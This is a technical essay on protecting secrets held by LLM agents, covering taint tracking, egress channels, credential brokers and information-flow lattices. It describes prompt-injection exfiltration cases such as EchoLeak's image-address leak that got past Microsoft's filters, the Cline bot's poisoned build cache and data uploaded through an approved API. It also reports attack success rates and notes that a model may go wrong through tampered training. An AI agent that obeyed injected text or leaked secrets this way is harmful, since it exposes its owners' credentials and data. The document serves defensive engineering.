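# Keeping secrets inside LLM agents: taint tracking and the rule that secret data and a way out must not coexist

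## How an agent comes to hold secrets and how they get out

An LLM agent is a program that gives a large language model (LLM) a task and a set of tools, such as a file reader, a web browser or an email client, and runs those tools when the model's output calls for them. Much of what makes an agent useful is data its owner would not publish: source code, customer records, private mail, and the API keys that let a program use a paid online service. The same agent can usually reach the internet, which gives that data a way out. Computer security has long studied how to control the flow of information, and one established method is taint tracking. A program marks secret data where it enters, copies the mark to whatever it computes from that data, and checks for the mark where data leaves. This makes it possible to apply a strict rule that an agent must never hold marked data while a way out is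 open.

Such a rule makes an agent much less useful, so it matters how agents come to hold secrets and how they leak them.

### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. As Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues describe in *Whispers in the Machine* (2024), ordinary code around the model, the orchestration layer, intercepts any piece of that text that has the form of a tool call, meaning a structured string that names a tool and gives its parameters. The orchestration layer runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input, and the model runs again on the longer input. The cycle stops when the model produces a final answer. The interaction begins as a transcript of two messages, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. After *n* steps it has become

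$$\tau_n = (x^{sys}, x^{usr}, a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n)$$

where each $a_i$ is either text from the model or a tool call with its parameters and output.

Each step adds an item to the agent's transcript, and no step removes one. If the agent opens a file containing a password at step 2, the password is in the model's input from step 3 onward and is still there at step 30, even if no step after step 3 needs it. A transcript has no equivalent of a local variable, which an ordinary program can drop when a function returns. Some agent frameworks shorten a long transcript by having the model summarise it, but this helps only partly, because the password is still in the model's input when it writes the summary and may be copied into it.

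A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) notes that agents often place credentials in the same context window as untrusted retrieved content. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern context flattening. The system prompt, the user's request, the private file and the web page all arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model has only a limited ability to treat some of them as commands and the rest as data.

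### One agent, one key

For example, a coding agent might have two tools. One reads files in a project folder, including one that holds a key to a payment service. The other fetches web pages so that the agent can look up documentation. A developer asks the agent to find out why a payment test fails.

The key is a *secret*, meaning data that must not reach anyone outside a stated set of readers, here the developer and the payment service. *Custody* of a secret means which components hold it, or data derived from it, at each moment. Before the task starts, only the file system has custody of the key. Once the agent opens the file, the context has it too, and if the model runs on another company's servers, so does that company. The *agent state* is everything that can influence a later step, including the context, variables, files, long-term memory and the set of tools currently enabled.

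Reading the key file is a *source*, a point where secret data enters the agent. The web fetch is a *sink*, a point where data leaves. *Taint* is the label on data that is secret or derives from something secret. The key carries it, and so do a re-encoded copy, a code snippet with the key pasted in, and a remark in the model's notes about the key's first four characters. Nobody can say exactly which data derives from a secret. *Tether* (2026), which describes a monitor that watches agents' operating-system calls, explains that reconstructing the exact lineage of data from such calls is generally undecidable, so a sound monitor has to mark too much data as tainted rather than too little.

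*Egress* is any action whose effect someone outside the trusted boundary can observe. The definition is deliberately wide because an action that looks like reading can leak a secret. In the example, the agent opens the key file, then fetches a web page whose address ends with the key. The server records the address, so whoever runs it can read the key there, even if the page it returns is blank.

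### The ways out

An auditor who lists only the tools with "send" in their names will miss most of the sinks. The table gives the common ones.

| Action | What carries the secret | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a web page | The address requested | The operator of the server |
| Showing an answer that contains an image | The image's address, which the user's browser or chat client fetches by itself | The operator of the server that hosts the image |
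| Showing a link | The link's address, once somebody clicks | The operator of the linked site |
| Sending an email or chat message, posting a comment, opening a pull request | The text, the attachment or the proposed code change | The recipient, or everyone who can read the page |
| Writing a log | Error messages, printed variables, recorded tool parameters | Everyone with access to the log, including an outside monitoring service |
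| Running code in a shell | Anything the process can read | Any machine that the network lets the process reach |
| Writing to a shared file, cache or memory | The stored entry | Every other agent or job that reads the store, and whoever those can reach |

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLM security, similarly notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that stolen data can reach an attacker through an API request, an image that loads, or even a link for the user to click. He advises users never to combine private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent.

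Some of the channels in the table are often underestimated. With an image or a link, the agent only prints text, and the user's own software makes the request. A process with a shell and a network connection can imitate most of the other channels. A shared store delays the leak and moves it somewhere else, so a log of the first agent's outbound traffic doesn't show it.

Where a request is sent from also affects how easily it can be detected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature with a Gmail account connected. An email with visually hidden instructions led the agent to find sensitive mail and visit a web address that contained it. The request left from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might hold no trace of it. The researchers reported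 that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests.

The table leaves out covert channels inside messages the agent has permission to send, such as information in their timing or wording.

### Who or what causes the leak

Prompt injection is the best-documented cause. An outsider's text enters the model's context with instructions in it, and the model follows them. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database executes text from a web form as a command. Training pushes models to give the system prompt priority, but Evertz and colleagues point out that no hard boundary enforces this. Hostile text can also reach the model without the user asking for it. Lan and colleagues single out chat systems that automatically preview every web address somebody mentions and feed the page's title and description to the model.

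An agent can also leak a secret without an attacker. The coding agent may paste the payment key into a public bug report because the report template has a field for the configuration, or print it while debugging. There is less evidence on how often this happens. Evertz and colleagues put a secret in the system prompts of two Llama models and asked each 100 harmless questions, such as whether it liked pineapple on pizza, and neither model revealed it. This is only mildly reassuring because, unlike a debugging session, such questions give the model no occasion to use the secret.

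The remaining possibility is that the model acts against its instructions without outside prompting, because somebody tampered with its training or because training went wrong without anyone noticing. An agent's owner can rarely rule this out by inspecting the model.

All three causes lead to a tool call or an answer that should not have happened, and a defence that relies on the model choosing well is weak against each of them. It is safer to assume that the model may produce any output at any step. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) builds much of this assumption into a formal threat model. The attacker writes the untrusted content, such as emails, web pages and tool replies, and determines which parts of it the model treats as instructions. The attacker also observes requests on the tools visible to it, for example when the agent fetches a page from the attacker's server.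 A theorem must hold for every choice of content and of which parts are treated as instructions. Dongol trusts the user's inputs, the monitor that allows or denies each request, and the agent's plan, which the system fixes before the agent reads anything untrusted. Side channels are out of scope. The model in this framework misbehaves only by obeying untrusted content, so the framework covers injection better than it covers a model that goes wrong by itself.

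For the coding agent, the trusted parts are the developer, the orchestration code, the operating system, the tool implementations, and whatever component checks actions before they take effect. The model provider must also be trusted, though less comfortably. It receives the whole context at every step, so unless it is a permitted reader of the secret, the agent breaks the rule as soon as it opens the file. The model's output is untrusted, as is any text from outside, such as web pages, incoming mail, issue titles, and the results of tools that return other people's words. The attacker can write outside text and run a server that records what arrives, but cannot alter the agent's code or log in to the machine. Lan et al. and Evertz et al. assume attackers of about this strength.

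### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), by Itay Ravia of that team, describes the attack first-hand. The attacker sends an employee one email. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves the email into its context along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead the model to pick the most sensitive item in the context and put it into the address of an image in the answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, the address carries that item to the attacker's server.

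The source was anything in Copilot's context: the chat history, the retrieved documents, and the names loaded at the start of the conversation. The sink was the image address. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send email by itself. An inventory of its tools would therefore have shown no obvious way out.

Microsoft had a classifier that screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a browser policy that restricted images to approved domains. The researchers got past all three. The browser policy worked as written, but one of the approved Microsoft services could relay a request to an outside address. A list of permitted destinations can't prevent leaks if any service on it forwards requests elsewhere.

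Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published the advisory on 11 June. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used for concrete data theft from a production system. That seems too strong, because Willison lists earlier reports of the same kind of exploit against ChatGPT (April 2023), Google Bard (November 2023) and Slack (August 2024). Ravia claims only that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product to need no particular action from the user, which is easier to defend.

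### The Cline credentials

In EchoLeak, a single assistant had both the secret and the way out. That was not so in the other case, where someone actually stole the secret.

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a bot that used Anthropic's model Claude to sort issues, the public bug reports on the project's GitHub page. According to Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), written for the company, any GitHub user could trigger the bot by opening an issue, and the bot could run shell commands. A stranger could therefore make the bot run their code by putting the right instructions in an issue's title.

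The job that ran the bot could read the code and write to issues. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the only secret directly exposed was a key to Anthropic's API. The credentials for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to a separate job, the nightly release, but the two jobs shared a cache of build files. An attacker who controlled the bot could leave altered files in the cache, and the release job would later load and run them with access to the publishing credentials.

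So the source was the release job's credentials, the sink was that job's network connection, and the bot gave an outsider a way to connect them. The bot never needed to hold the publishing credentials itself. A check limited to the bot's own context would have found the Anthropic key but missed the release job's more dangerous secrets. This is a strong reason to treat a shared store as a way out even when no outsider can read it directly, since the agent can also use it to influence components that hold more secrets than it does.

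Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours. This version also installed OpenClaw, a program that Rizwan describes as legitimate and harmless. He reports no theft of user data.

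How the thief got the token is less certain than many retellings suggest. Khan found signs of cache tampering in release runs that failed between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the bot the most obvious way in but does not claim to have proved that the thief used it. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the thief spotted Khan's proof of concept before he published his findings and got in through the bot. The AI Incident Database qualifies its account with "reportedly".

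Cline has since withdrawn the bot, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and given up long-lived npm tokens altogether.

### How often agents leak under test

Incidents show that a route exists, but measuring how reliably an attacker can use it takes experiments, which have some limits.

Evertz and colleagues hid a secret in an agent's surroundings, told the agent to keep it confidential, and counted a leak whenever the exact string appeared in the model's output. In an opening trial, the agent had access to Google Mail and Google Drive, with a malicious email in the inbox and a four-digit password in a document. They made 100 attempts on each of two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), and the agent emailed out the password in 198 of the 200. The other two attempts failed because the agent used its tools badly.

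The main experiment tested six open models in ten agent configurations, with simulated email, notes, calendar and cloud storage. It used 14 attack techniques and 20 arrangements of which tool held the attack and which held the secret. When the prompt was just a plain demand for the secret, most agents leaked it in 1 to 7% of attempts, though Llama 3.1 70B did so in 39%. The attack techniques multiplied these rates by 1.3 to 8.0. Adding defences, such as tags around untrusted text and classifiers that screen the input, cut success rates by factors of 1.5 to 2.7, but the worst agent still leaked the secret in 24% of attempts.

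In the paper's most quoted result, attacks extracted a secret from the system prompt in 14.6% of trials on Llama 3.1 8B and 22.4% on the 70B model when the models had no tools. When the secret was instead accessible through a single tool, the rates were 20.3% and 63.0%. Evertz and colleagues conclude that tools amplify leakage, and their introduction adds that this happens even without an attacker. The claim about leakage without an attacker lacks support, since every trial with a tool included an attack. It is plausible that tools amplify leakage, but the two set-ups also differed in where the secret was stored and what the attack asked for. Asking an agent to fetch a file and report its contents is a more ordinary request than asking it to reveal its secret key.

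Counting strings in the model's output is also a poor measure of egress, because a secret can leave while the answer looks innocent. Lan and colleagues at eBay measured the traffic instead. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, with a secret placed directly in its context, and the user always asked it to summarise a page. They varied where the attacker's instructions sat on the page (the title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the instructions asked for the secret whole or split over several requests. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those successes, the answer shown to the user was harmless. The server received nothing in 120 control runs with clean pages.

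Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. Across the paper's full results, a request got out in 238 of 240 runs when the instructions asked for the whole secret and in 185 of 240 when they asked for fragments. Fragments are still a serious problem for anyone inspecting outgoing traffic, because four characters of a key look much like routine telemetry.

Lan and colleagues then tried defences, with 30 runs for each, on a combination that had leaked every time. A stern system prompt reduced leakage to 67%. Tags around the untrusted text changed nothing, and the two together reduced it to 57%. A list of permitted domains stopped every request, but this was an easy test because the experimenters had chosen an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the list. In EchoLeak, the data got out through a permitted domain that relayed it. Two filters that inspected the content of requests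 also let nothing through, but these results are hard to interpret because the agent attempted fewer requests. The share of runs with an attempt fell to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other, although the described set-up included nothing that would alert the model to a filter.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions favour the attacker. They tested one small model, with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view, and did not test leaks through DNS lookups or timing. The taint tracking they propose as a remedy marks the attacker's text to stop it from steering tools, whereas the taint in the coding example marks the secret.

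All the models in both experiments date from 2024, even though Evertz and colleagues reran theirs as late as November 2025. Some newer measurements show much lower success rates, but the rates can depend on how the attack is worded. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), ten classes of injection extracted a protected secret from Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5% of attempts, from GPT-4o mini in 10%, and from GPT-4o never. When the request was reworded, for instance as a required "integrity signature", the strongest wordings raised GPT-4o's rate from 0 to 100%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These successes cover hijacked agents in general, not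 only leaked secrets. The most recent study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), is a capture-the-flag exercise whose main finding is its title.

The competition's low rates are averages over all the attempts, good and bad, that hundreds of people made. Cline's bot used Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the best score, but Khan's injection worked on every attempt when he tested it on a copy of the project.

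## Deciding whether the model needs to see the secret at all

An agent's owner should first ask which secrets the model does not need to see. If a key never enters the agent's state, the agent cannot leak it, however an attacker words the request.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher phished an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a ready-made prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step told the agent to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools store access keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did this in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concludes that only the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or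 keeping the file out of reach.

### Credentials and content

An agent can use a credential without the model seeing it. The coding agent with the payment key needs the payment service to accept a request, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the key's characters, so another component can hold the key and use it for the agent. Secret content, such as an email the model summarises or source code it repairs, has to enter the context because the model must read it to do the task. From then on, the agent system must label the content and track the label.

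Some credentials arrive in the content an agent reads. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* distinguishes these "environmental" credentials, such as one-time passwords in email, from the API keys and access tokens that tools use. It also describes vaults that store tokens away from the agent's code, but a vault doesn't protect a one-time password in a mailbox that the agent reads.

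Many agents hold keys that they need to use but not see. The survey notes that popular frameworks guide developers to store API keys unencrypted in environment variables, which programs started by the agent can usually read. A Japanese trade article, @IT's *その.envのAPIキーが、AIエージェントを「内通者」に変える*, cites a scan of more than 5,200 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on long-lived static credentials, and 79% of the API keys came from environment variables. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports 12 API keys in the shell start-up file of a single agent at a healthcare technology company.

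### A brokered call, step by step

A broker is a trusted component that uses a credential on the agent's behalf without showing it to the model. Suppose the coding agent needs the details of the failed test payment.

1. Before the task starts, the developer stores the payment key with the broker and records which host may receive it and which agents may use it.
2. The agent asks for the call without supplying the key. Depending on the design, it names a connector such as "payments", presents an opaque handle (a string that stands for a permission and reveals nothing about the key), or sends an ordinary request with a dummy value in the key's place.
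3. The broker identifies the caller. In the open-source gateway that Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes, the agent sends a separate gateway key, which the gateway looks up to find the agent's role. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, have the operating system report which process is at the other end of the connection, so an agent cannot pose as another.
4. The broker checks the request against its policy, for example whether this agent may read payments from this host. A request that fails goes no further.
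5. The broker takes the real key from its store and adds it to the request, inside its own process. Cloudflare lets developers write this step as a short function for each destination, and the function can supply different keys to different sandboxes.
6. The broker sends the request, removes any copy of the key from the reply, and passes the rest to the agent.

The agent's transcript now contains the request and the payment details. Only the broker and the payment service have had custody of the key.

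Adding the key is harder when the agent runs ordinary programs such as git or npm, because they encrypt their traffic before it reaches the broker, and a proxy can't insert a key into encrypted traffic. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives two solutions. The agent can call a purpose-built tool, and a service outside the agent's boundary then makes the authenticated request. Alternatively, the operator can install the proxy's certificate in the agent's container so the proxy can decrypt each request, add the key and encrypt it again. The certificate method works for any web service without a new tool, but some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly. Those connections fail if the container has no other route to the network.

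Docker's sandboxes for coding agents can give a program a placeholder instead of a real key. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the program finds the placeholder in the environment variable where it expects the key. A proxy on the host machine swaps in the real key only if the placeholder appears in a request header and the request is going to a host on the user's list. The proxy does not replace placeholders in the request body. If it did, a hijacked agent could write the placeholder into a public comment on an approved site, and the proxy would publish the key.

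### Three designs and how their authors tested them

Brokers differ mainly in what they give the agent in place of the key and how closely they examine each request. Maiti puts a proxy in a sidecar, a second container beside the agent's. Jin and colleagues give the agent narrow permissions that work only within one session. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vault that attaches keys to requests as they leave the agent's sandbox.

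| Design | What the agent has instead of the key | What limits the key's use |
|---|---|---|
| Sidecar proxy (Maiti) | The address of a proxy on its own machine | A list of destinations, a request rate and a size limit |
| CapSeal (Jin and colleagues) | A handle that works only in its own session | An expiry time, a quota of calls, and fixed rules on method, host, path and the structure of the request body |
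| Vault boundary (Kenney and colleagues) | The name of a connector | The one web origin in the connector's configuration |

In all three cases the authors evaluated their own design, and the tests vary a good deal in what they can show.

Maiti documents the problem but gives little evidence that his solution works. An automated audit on 11 March 2026 found four serious faults on three of the fleet's nine machines, including the 12 exposed keys and configuration files that any process on the machine could read. The operators removed the keys from the start-up files and tightened file permissions the same day. However, Maiti lists the sidecar as part of the architecture the fleet is migrating to, and the newest machine image still kept its keys in a file. His claim that the sidecar eliminates this kind of exposure is plausible, but it rests on the design, not a test.

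In CapSeal, permission to make web requests is much narrower than permission to use a proxy. A handle might allow only POST requests to one path on one host, with a body that fits a fixed template. The broker rejects any authorisation header the agent supplies. Each call also carries a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so someone who records a valid call cannot send it again.

For SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines, CapSeal's broker runs the command itself. It checks the remote machine's identity and limits the command, its arguments and the size of the output. Docker's sandboxes instead forward the user's SSH agent, a small program that signs login requests. Processes in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot read the private key. Jin and colleagues reject forwarding because its misuse is hard to limit. Rejecting it seems right for a production server,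 although forwarding is more convenient for ordinary work with git.

Jin and colleagues compared their prototype, CapSeal, with two baselines that gave the agent its secrets directly. When scripted prompts tried to extract an API key for a web service, both baselines exposed the key in every trial, while CapSeal never did. The design nearly guarantees this result, since an agent under CapSeal has no key to reveal, but the test confirms that the key didn't come back through the broker in these trials.

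The other security results are less informative. CapSeal leaked no SSH keys, but neither did either baseline, so this result shows no improvement. No system, with or without CapSeal, let through a request outside the permitted hosts, paths or commands. The attacks were evidently too weak to test whether CapSeal prevents misuse of a credential, which is arguably the harder problem.

CapSeal added little delay. The median web request took 0.309 milliseconds with it and 0.160 without it, and an SSH command took 7.678 instead of 7.470. These figures come from local test servers, but an extra fifth of a millisecond would hardly matter next to the time a model takes to respond.

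Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the sandbox where the agent's code normally runs and searched for the key in environment variables, common credential files and the request as the code had prepared it. They also called three echo services, websites that return whatever request they receive, to check whether the vault had attached the key to requests to the wrong host. They set the expected result of each probe in advance, and all 16 probes matched.

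The run with a GitHub connector is the most convincing part. The code supplied no credential, but its request to GitHub succeeded as an authenticated user. With the same connector attached, a call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication. These results show that the vault was working and did not send its key everywhere.

The other run used a connector for FRED, an economic data service. The vault's configuration put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so the call failed. Kenney and colleagues report this as a misconfiguration that disclosed nothing. The failure also weakens that run's clean results, because no successful call confirmed that the vault was attaching a key.

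Sixteen probes are a reasonable functional check, but they can't show how well the vault resists a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, a compromised destination, or the renewal of login tokens, and they don't claim to have verified how the vault stores keys or separates customers.

Some outside evidence supports a similar design. Anthropic's hosted agent service originally ran model-generated code in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the replacement, in which a proxy receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the external service. Pluto Security's *securing claude managed agents* reports that vault credentials never enter the sandbox and that the network controls worked in testing. It also warns that the default setting allows unrestricted outbound access, so customers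 have to switch the controls on.

For git, Anthropic instead uses a repository's access token to clone the code when the sandbox starts, then includes the token in the local copy's configuration for connecting to the remote repository. Anyone copying this arrangement should check where the token ends up, because git normally stores a remote's address in a plain text file inside the repository, and a token written into that address can be read there.

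### Misusing a key without holding it

An agent that can't read the payment key can still spend money with it. If the key permits refunds and the broker forwards refund requests, injected text can lead the agent to issue a refund. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who lacks that authority.

Brokering still helps here. An attacker who steals a key can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it, whereas an attacker who only steers the agent has to work through the broker while the agent is running. But brokering does not narrow what the service lets a valid key do. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4 and for indirect prompt injection from 25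 to 12, while the score for a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are their own judgements, but the order makes sense because a vault leaves the key's permissions unchanged.

The main control is narrow scope, and the safest place to set it is at the service. A read-only payment key can't issue refunds even if somebody misconfigures the broker. Where the service offers only broad keys, the broker has to restrict methods, paths and request bodies. The broker's defaults also need checking. In the gateway that Help Net Security describes, an agent's profile determines which tools it may call, but a gateway key with no fixed profile lets the caller name any profile, so anyone who steals the key can choose their own permissions. Unlike a connector name, which is useless to a stranger, the gateway key the agent holds is itself a credential.

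Anthropic cautions against relying on scope alone, because narrowing a token relies on an assumption about what a model can't do with it, and models keep improving. That is a good reason to keep the token out of the sandbox as well as narrowing it. The same caution applies to any narrow authority the broker exposes.

Giving a credential a short lifetime limits how long it can be misused. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain. The virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a token with reduced permissions for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own credentials. Expiry won't stop an attack that needs only one call, so Kenney and colleagues recommend human approval for transfers, deletions and other consequential actions. Approval prompts have to be rare to be useful, because Anthropic found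 that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of such prompts and paid less attention as the number grew.

### What comes back and what goes out

A service can accidentally return the broker's key to the agent. An error page, for example, might quote the request, including the header with the key. Permit.io's documentation page *Credentials & Connections* describes a filter that removes the injected secret from the service's response. The filter is on by default, and users can set it separately for each credential.

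A filter that searches for the exact injected key would miss an encoded copy of it, or a new secret such as the token that a login request returns. Docker has an option that passes these token responses into the sandbox unchanged, and its documentation warns that this reduces isolation. A broker that handles logins should keep the new token and return only a confirmation. For other calls, it can pass on just the fields the agent needs, which is safer than trying to recognise every secret in the reply.

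The outgoing request needs as much care, because a brokered call still sends data out. A broker that hides the payment key does not stop the agent from putting a customer's record in the same request. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes test tasks in which the agent does something reasonable but attaches a configuration file or debugging note that contains credentials. The outside service receives the credentials in the call, and the local log of tool calls keeps another copy.

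As in EchoLeak, data left Claude Cowork through an approved destination, Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to function. Outside researchers placed a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and the researchers' API key. The agent followed the instructions, read other files there and uploaded them to the researchers' Anthropic account. Anthropic now says that each entry on a list of permitted domains grants every function that the domain offers. Its fix was a proxy that passes a request to the API only if the request carries the session's own token.

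A fixed destination therefore has to specify an account and operation as well as a domain. CapSeal's refusal of agent-supplied authorisation headers should block the same trick. Neither measure prevents leaks through a service where the legitimate account can publish. An agent with permission to comment on a public GitHub issue can put private source code in the comment while using the correct host, account and method. A fixed template for the request body helps only if it leaves little room for free text. The coexistence rule, which forbids tainted data and an open way out at the same time, so has to count brokered calls as ways out.

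Logs need redaction as well. The gateway described in Help Net Security's article, in its demonstration set-up, stores the full text of model requests and responses by default, up to 1 MiB each. Kenney and colleagues advise keeping the connector's name and the policy decision but removing authorisation headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses. Secrets in the request and response bodies need to be removed too, or the log becomes another copy of everything the agent has read.

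Brokers also concentrate many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored for their applications. Operators should be wary of writing their own broker. Anthropic says the established isolation software in its products held up, while the proxy it built itself failed.

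### Sorting an agent's secrets

An auditor can start with a list of every secret within the agent's reach and ask three questions about each.

1. Does the model need to know what the secret says to do the task? If so, the system must track it.
2. Can a component outside the agent perform the operation that needs the secret, with a fixed destination and a limited set of actions? If not, the agent has to hold the secret and the system must track it.
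3. Can the agent get the same value another way, for instance from a project file, an environment variable, a log or a reply? If so, the secret needs tracking until someone closes that route.

The third question is easy to neglect. Moving the payment key to a broker achieves little if an old configuration file containing the key is still in the project folder. Read-only access doesn't help, because reading the file is enough to expose the key. Anthropic's deployment guide lists files that often contain secrets, such as `.env` files, cloud credential files and private keys, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

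Here is how the procedure sorts six secrets that a coding or support agent might encounter.

| Secret | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| API key for a payment service | Brokered | The agent needs only the service's answer. The developer must also delete the key from the project folder. |
| SSH key for a deployment server | Brokered | The broker can log in and run a short list of commands. |
| Password for a customer database | Brokered | The broker can run the query. The rows it returns are content and need their own label. |
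| One-time login code in an email | Must be tracked | An agent that reads the mailbox also reads the code. |
| Customer's complaint that mentions an illness | Must be tracked | The model has to read the complaint to answer it. |
| Unreleased source code | Must be tracked | The model can't repair code it hasn't seen. |

Some of these results depend on how the owner builds the system. The login code becomes a brokered secret if a separate component reads the mailbox, completes the login and withholds that message from the agent. The complaint would still need tracking without the customer's name, because the description of the illness might identify the customer.

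## Following the taint through context, files and memory

Secrets that a broker can't keep from the model need labels that stay correct while the agent copies, quotes and summarises the data. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) worked out the rules for updating such labels in computer systems generally, and recent designs for agents follow them closely.

### Public, secret and the join

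The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret. Data may flow from a public place to a secret one but not back. Anything a program computes is secret if any input was secret.

Denning's model allows any finite set of labels with an order between them. $A \sqsubseteq B$ means that data labelled $A$ may flow to a place labelled $B$. Combined data takes the *join* of the labels, written $A \sqcup B$, which is the lowest label that lies at or above both:

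$$A \sqsubseteq A \sqcup B, \qquad B \sqsubseteq A \sqcup B, \qquad \text{and if } A \sqsubseteq C \text{ and } B \sqsubseteq C, \text{ then } A \sqcup B \sqsubseteq C$$

A finite set of labels with such an order, a lowest label and a join for every pair is a *lattice*.

Denning shows what goes wrong without these conditions. Suppose the rules let a program copy file 1 to file 2 and file 2 to file 3, but forbid copying file 1 straight to file 3. The ban is pointless, because the two permitted copies have the same effect. So the order has to be transitive, which means a sequence of steps is safe whenever each step is safe. A monitor can therefore check an agent one action at a time, as long as the labels are right.

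### Sets of permitted readers

Two labels can't express that the payment service may see a key while GitHub may not. The label can instead be the set of people and services allowed to read the data. A smaller set is a higher label, and the join of two reader sets is their intersection, $R_1 \sqcup R_2 = R_1 \cap R_2$. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with four users. If the first three may read one document and the last three may read another, only the second and third may read text that draws on both.

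In the coding example, the developer and the payment service may read the payment key. Suppose the developer and the support team may read a customer's record. If the agent writes a note that quotes both, only the developer may read the note. The agent may send data to a group only if every recipient is in the data's reader set, and data with an empty reader set can't go to anyone. The model's provider must also be in the reader set of everything the model reads.

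Denning's own example is the reverse of this. Her labels list the kinds of information in a file (medical, financial, criminal), and a file made by combining two others gets the union of their lists.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) shows what reader sets require in practice. Before the agent starts work, somebody registers each sensitive record with its owner, category and text, and the set of people allowed to receive it. The system then keeps a list of the records the agent has come across. This list takes more space than a single intersected set of readers, but it preserves the reason a given recipient is ruled out.

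Most agent designs pair the confidentiality label, which determines where a secret may go, with a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written the data. The trust label helps against prompt injection. These designs compute the join separately for each label.

### How each action changes the labels

Google DeepMind's monitor, Tether, keeps a small state that it updates after every permitted action. *Tether* writes the state as

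$$S = \langle \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{P}, \sigma \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the context label, a single label for everything in the model's context. $\mathcal{P}$ is the agent's privilege, either ordinary user or administrator. The map $\sigma$ assigns a label to each resource, such as a file or a network host. A file has separate labels for its content and for metadata such as its location and size.

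At the start, $\mathcal{T}$ is the lowest label and the owner's patterns fill in $\sigma$. One pattern in the paper marks any path ending in `/id_rsa`, a common name for a private SSH key, as Secret. A file that matches several patterns gets the join of their labels, and a file that matches none gets a default. In the paper's examples the default is Public, so a secret file the owner forgot to list starts with no protection.

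Tether infers what a command does by tracing its system calls, and translates it into the actions in the table below, which leaves out some details about metadata.

| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| Read file $r$, or receive a reply from host $r$, into the context | $\mathcal{T} \leftarrow \mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(r)$ |
| Write from the context to file $r$ | $\sigma(r) \leftarrow \sigma(r) \sqcup \mathcal{T}$ |
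| Create file $r$ | $\sigma(r) \leftarrow \mathcal{T}$ |
| Copy file $s$ to $d$, or download from host $s$ straight to $d$ | $\sigma(d) \leftarrow \sigma(s)$ |
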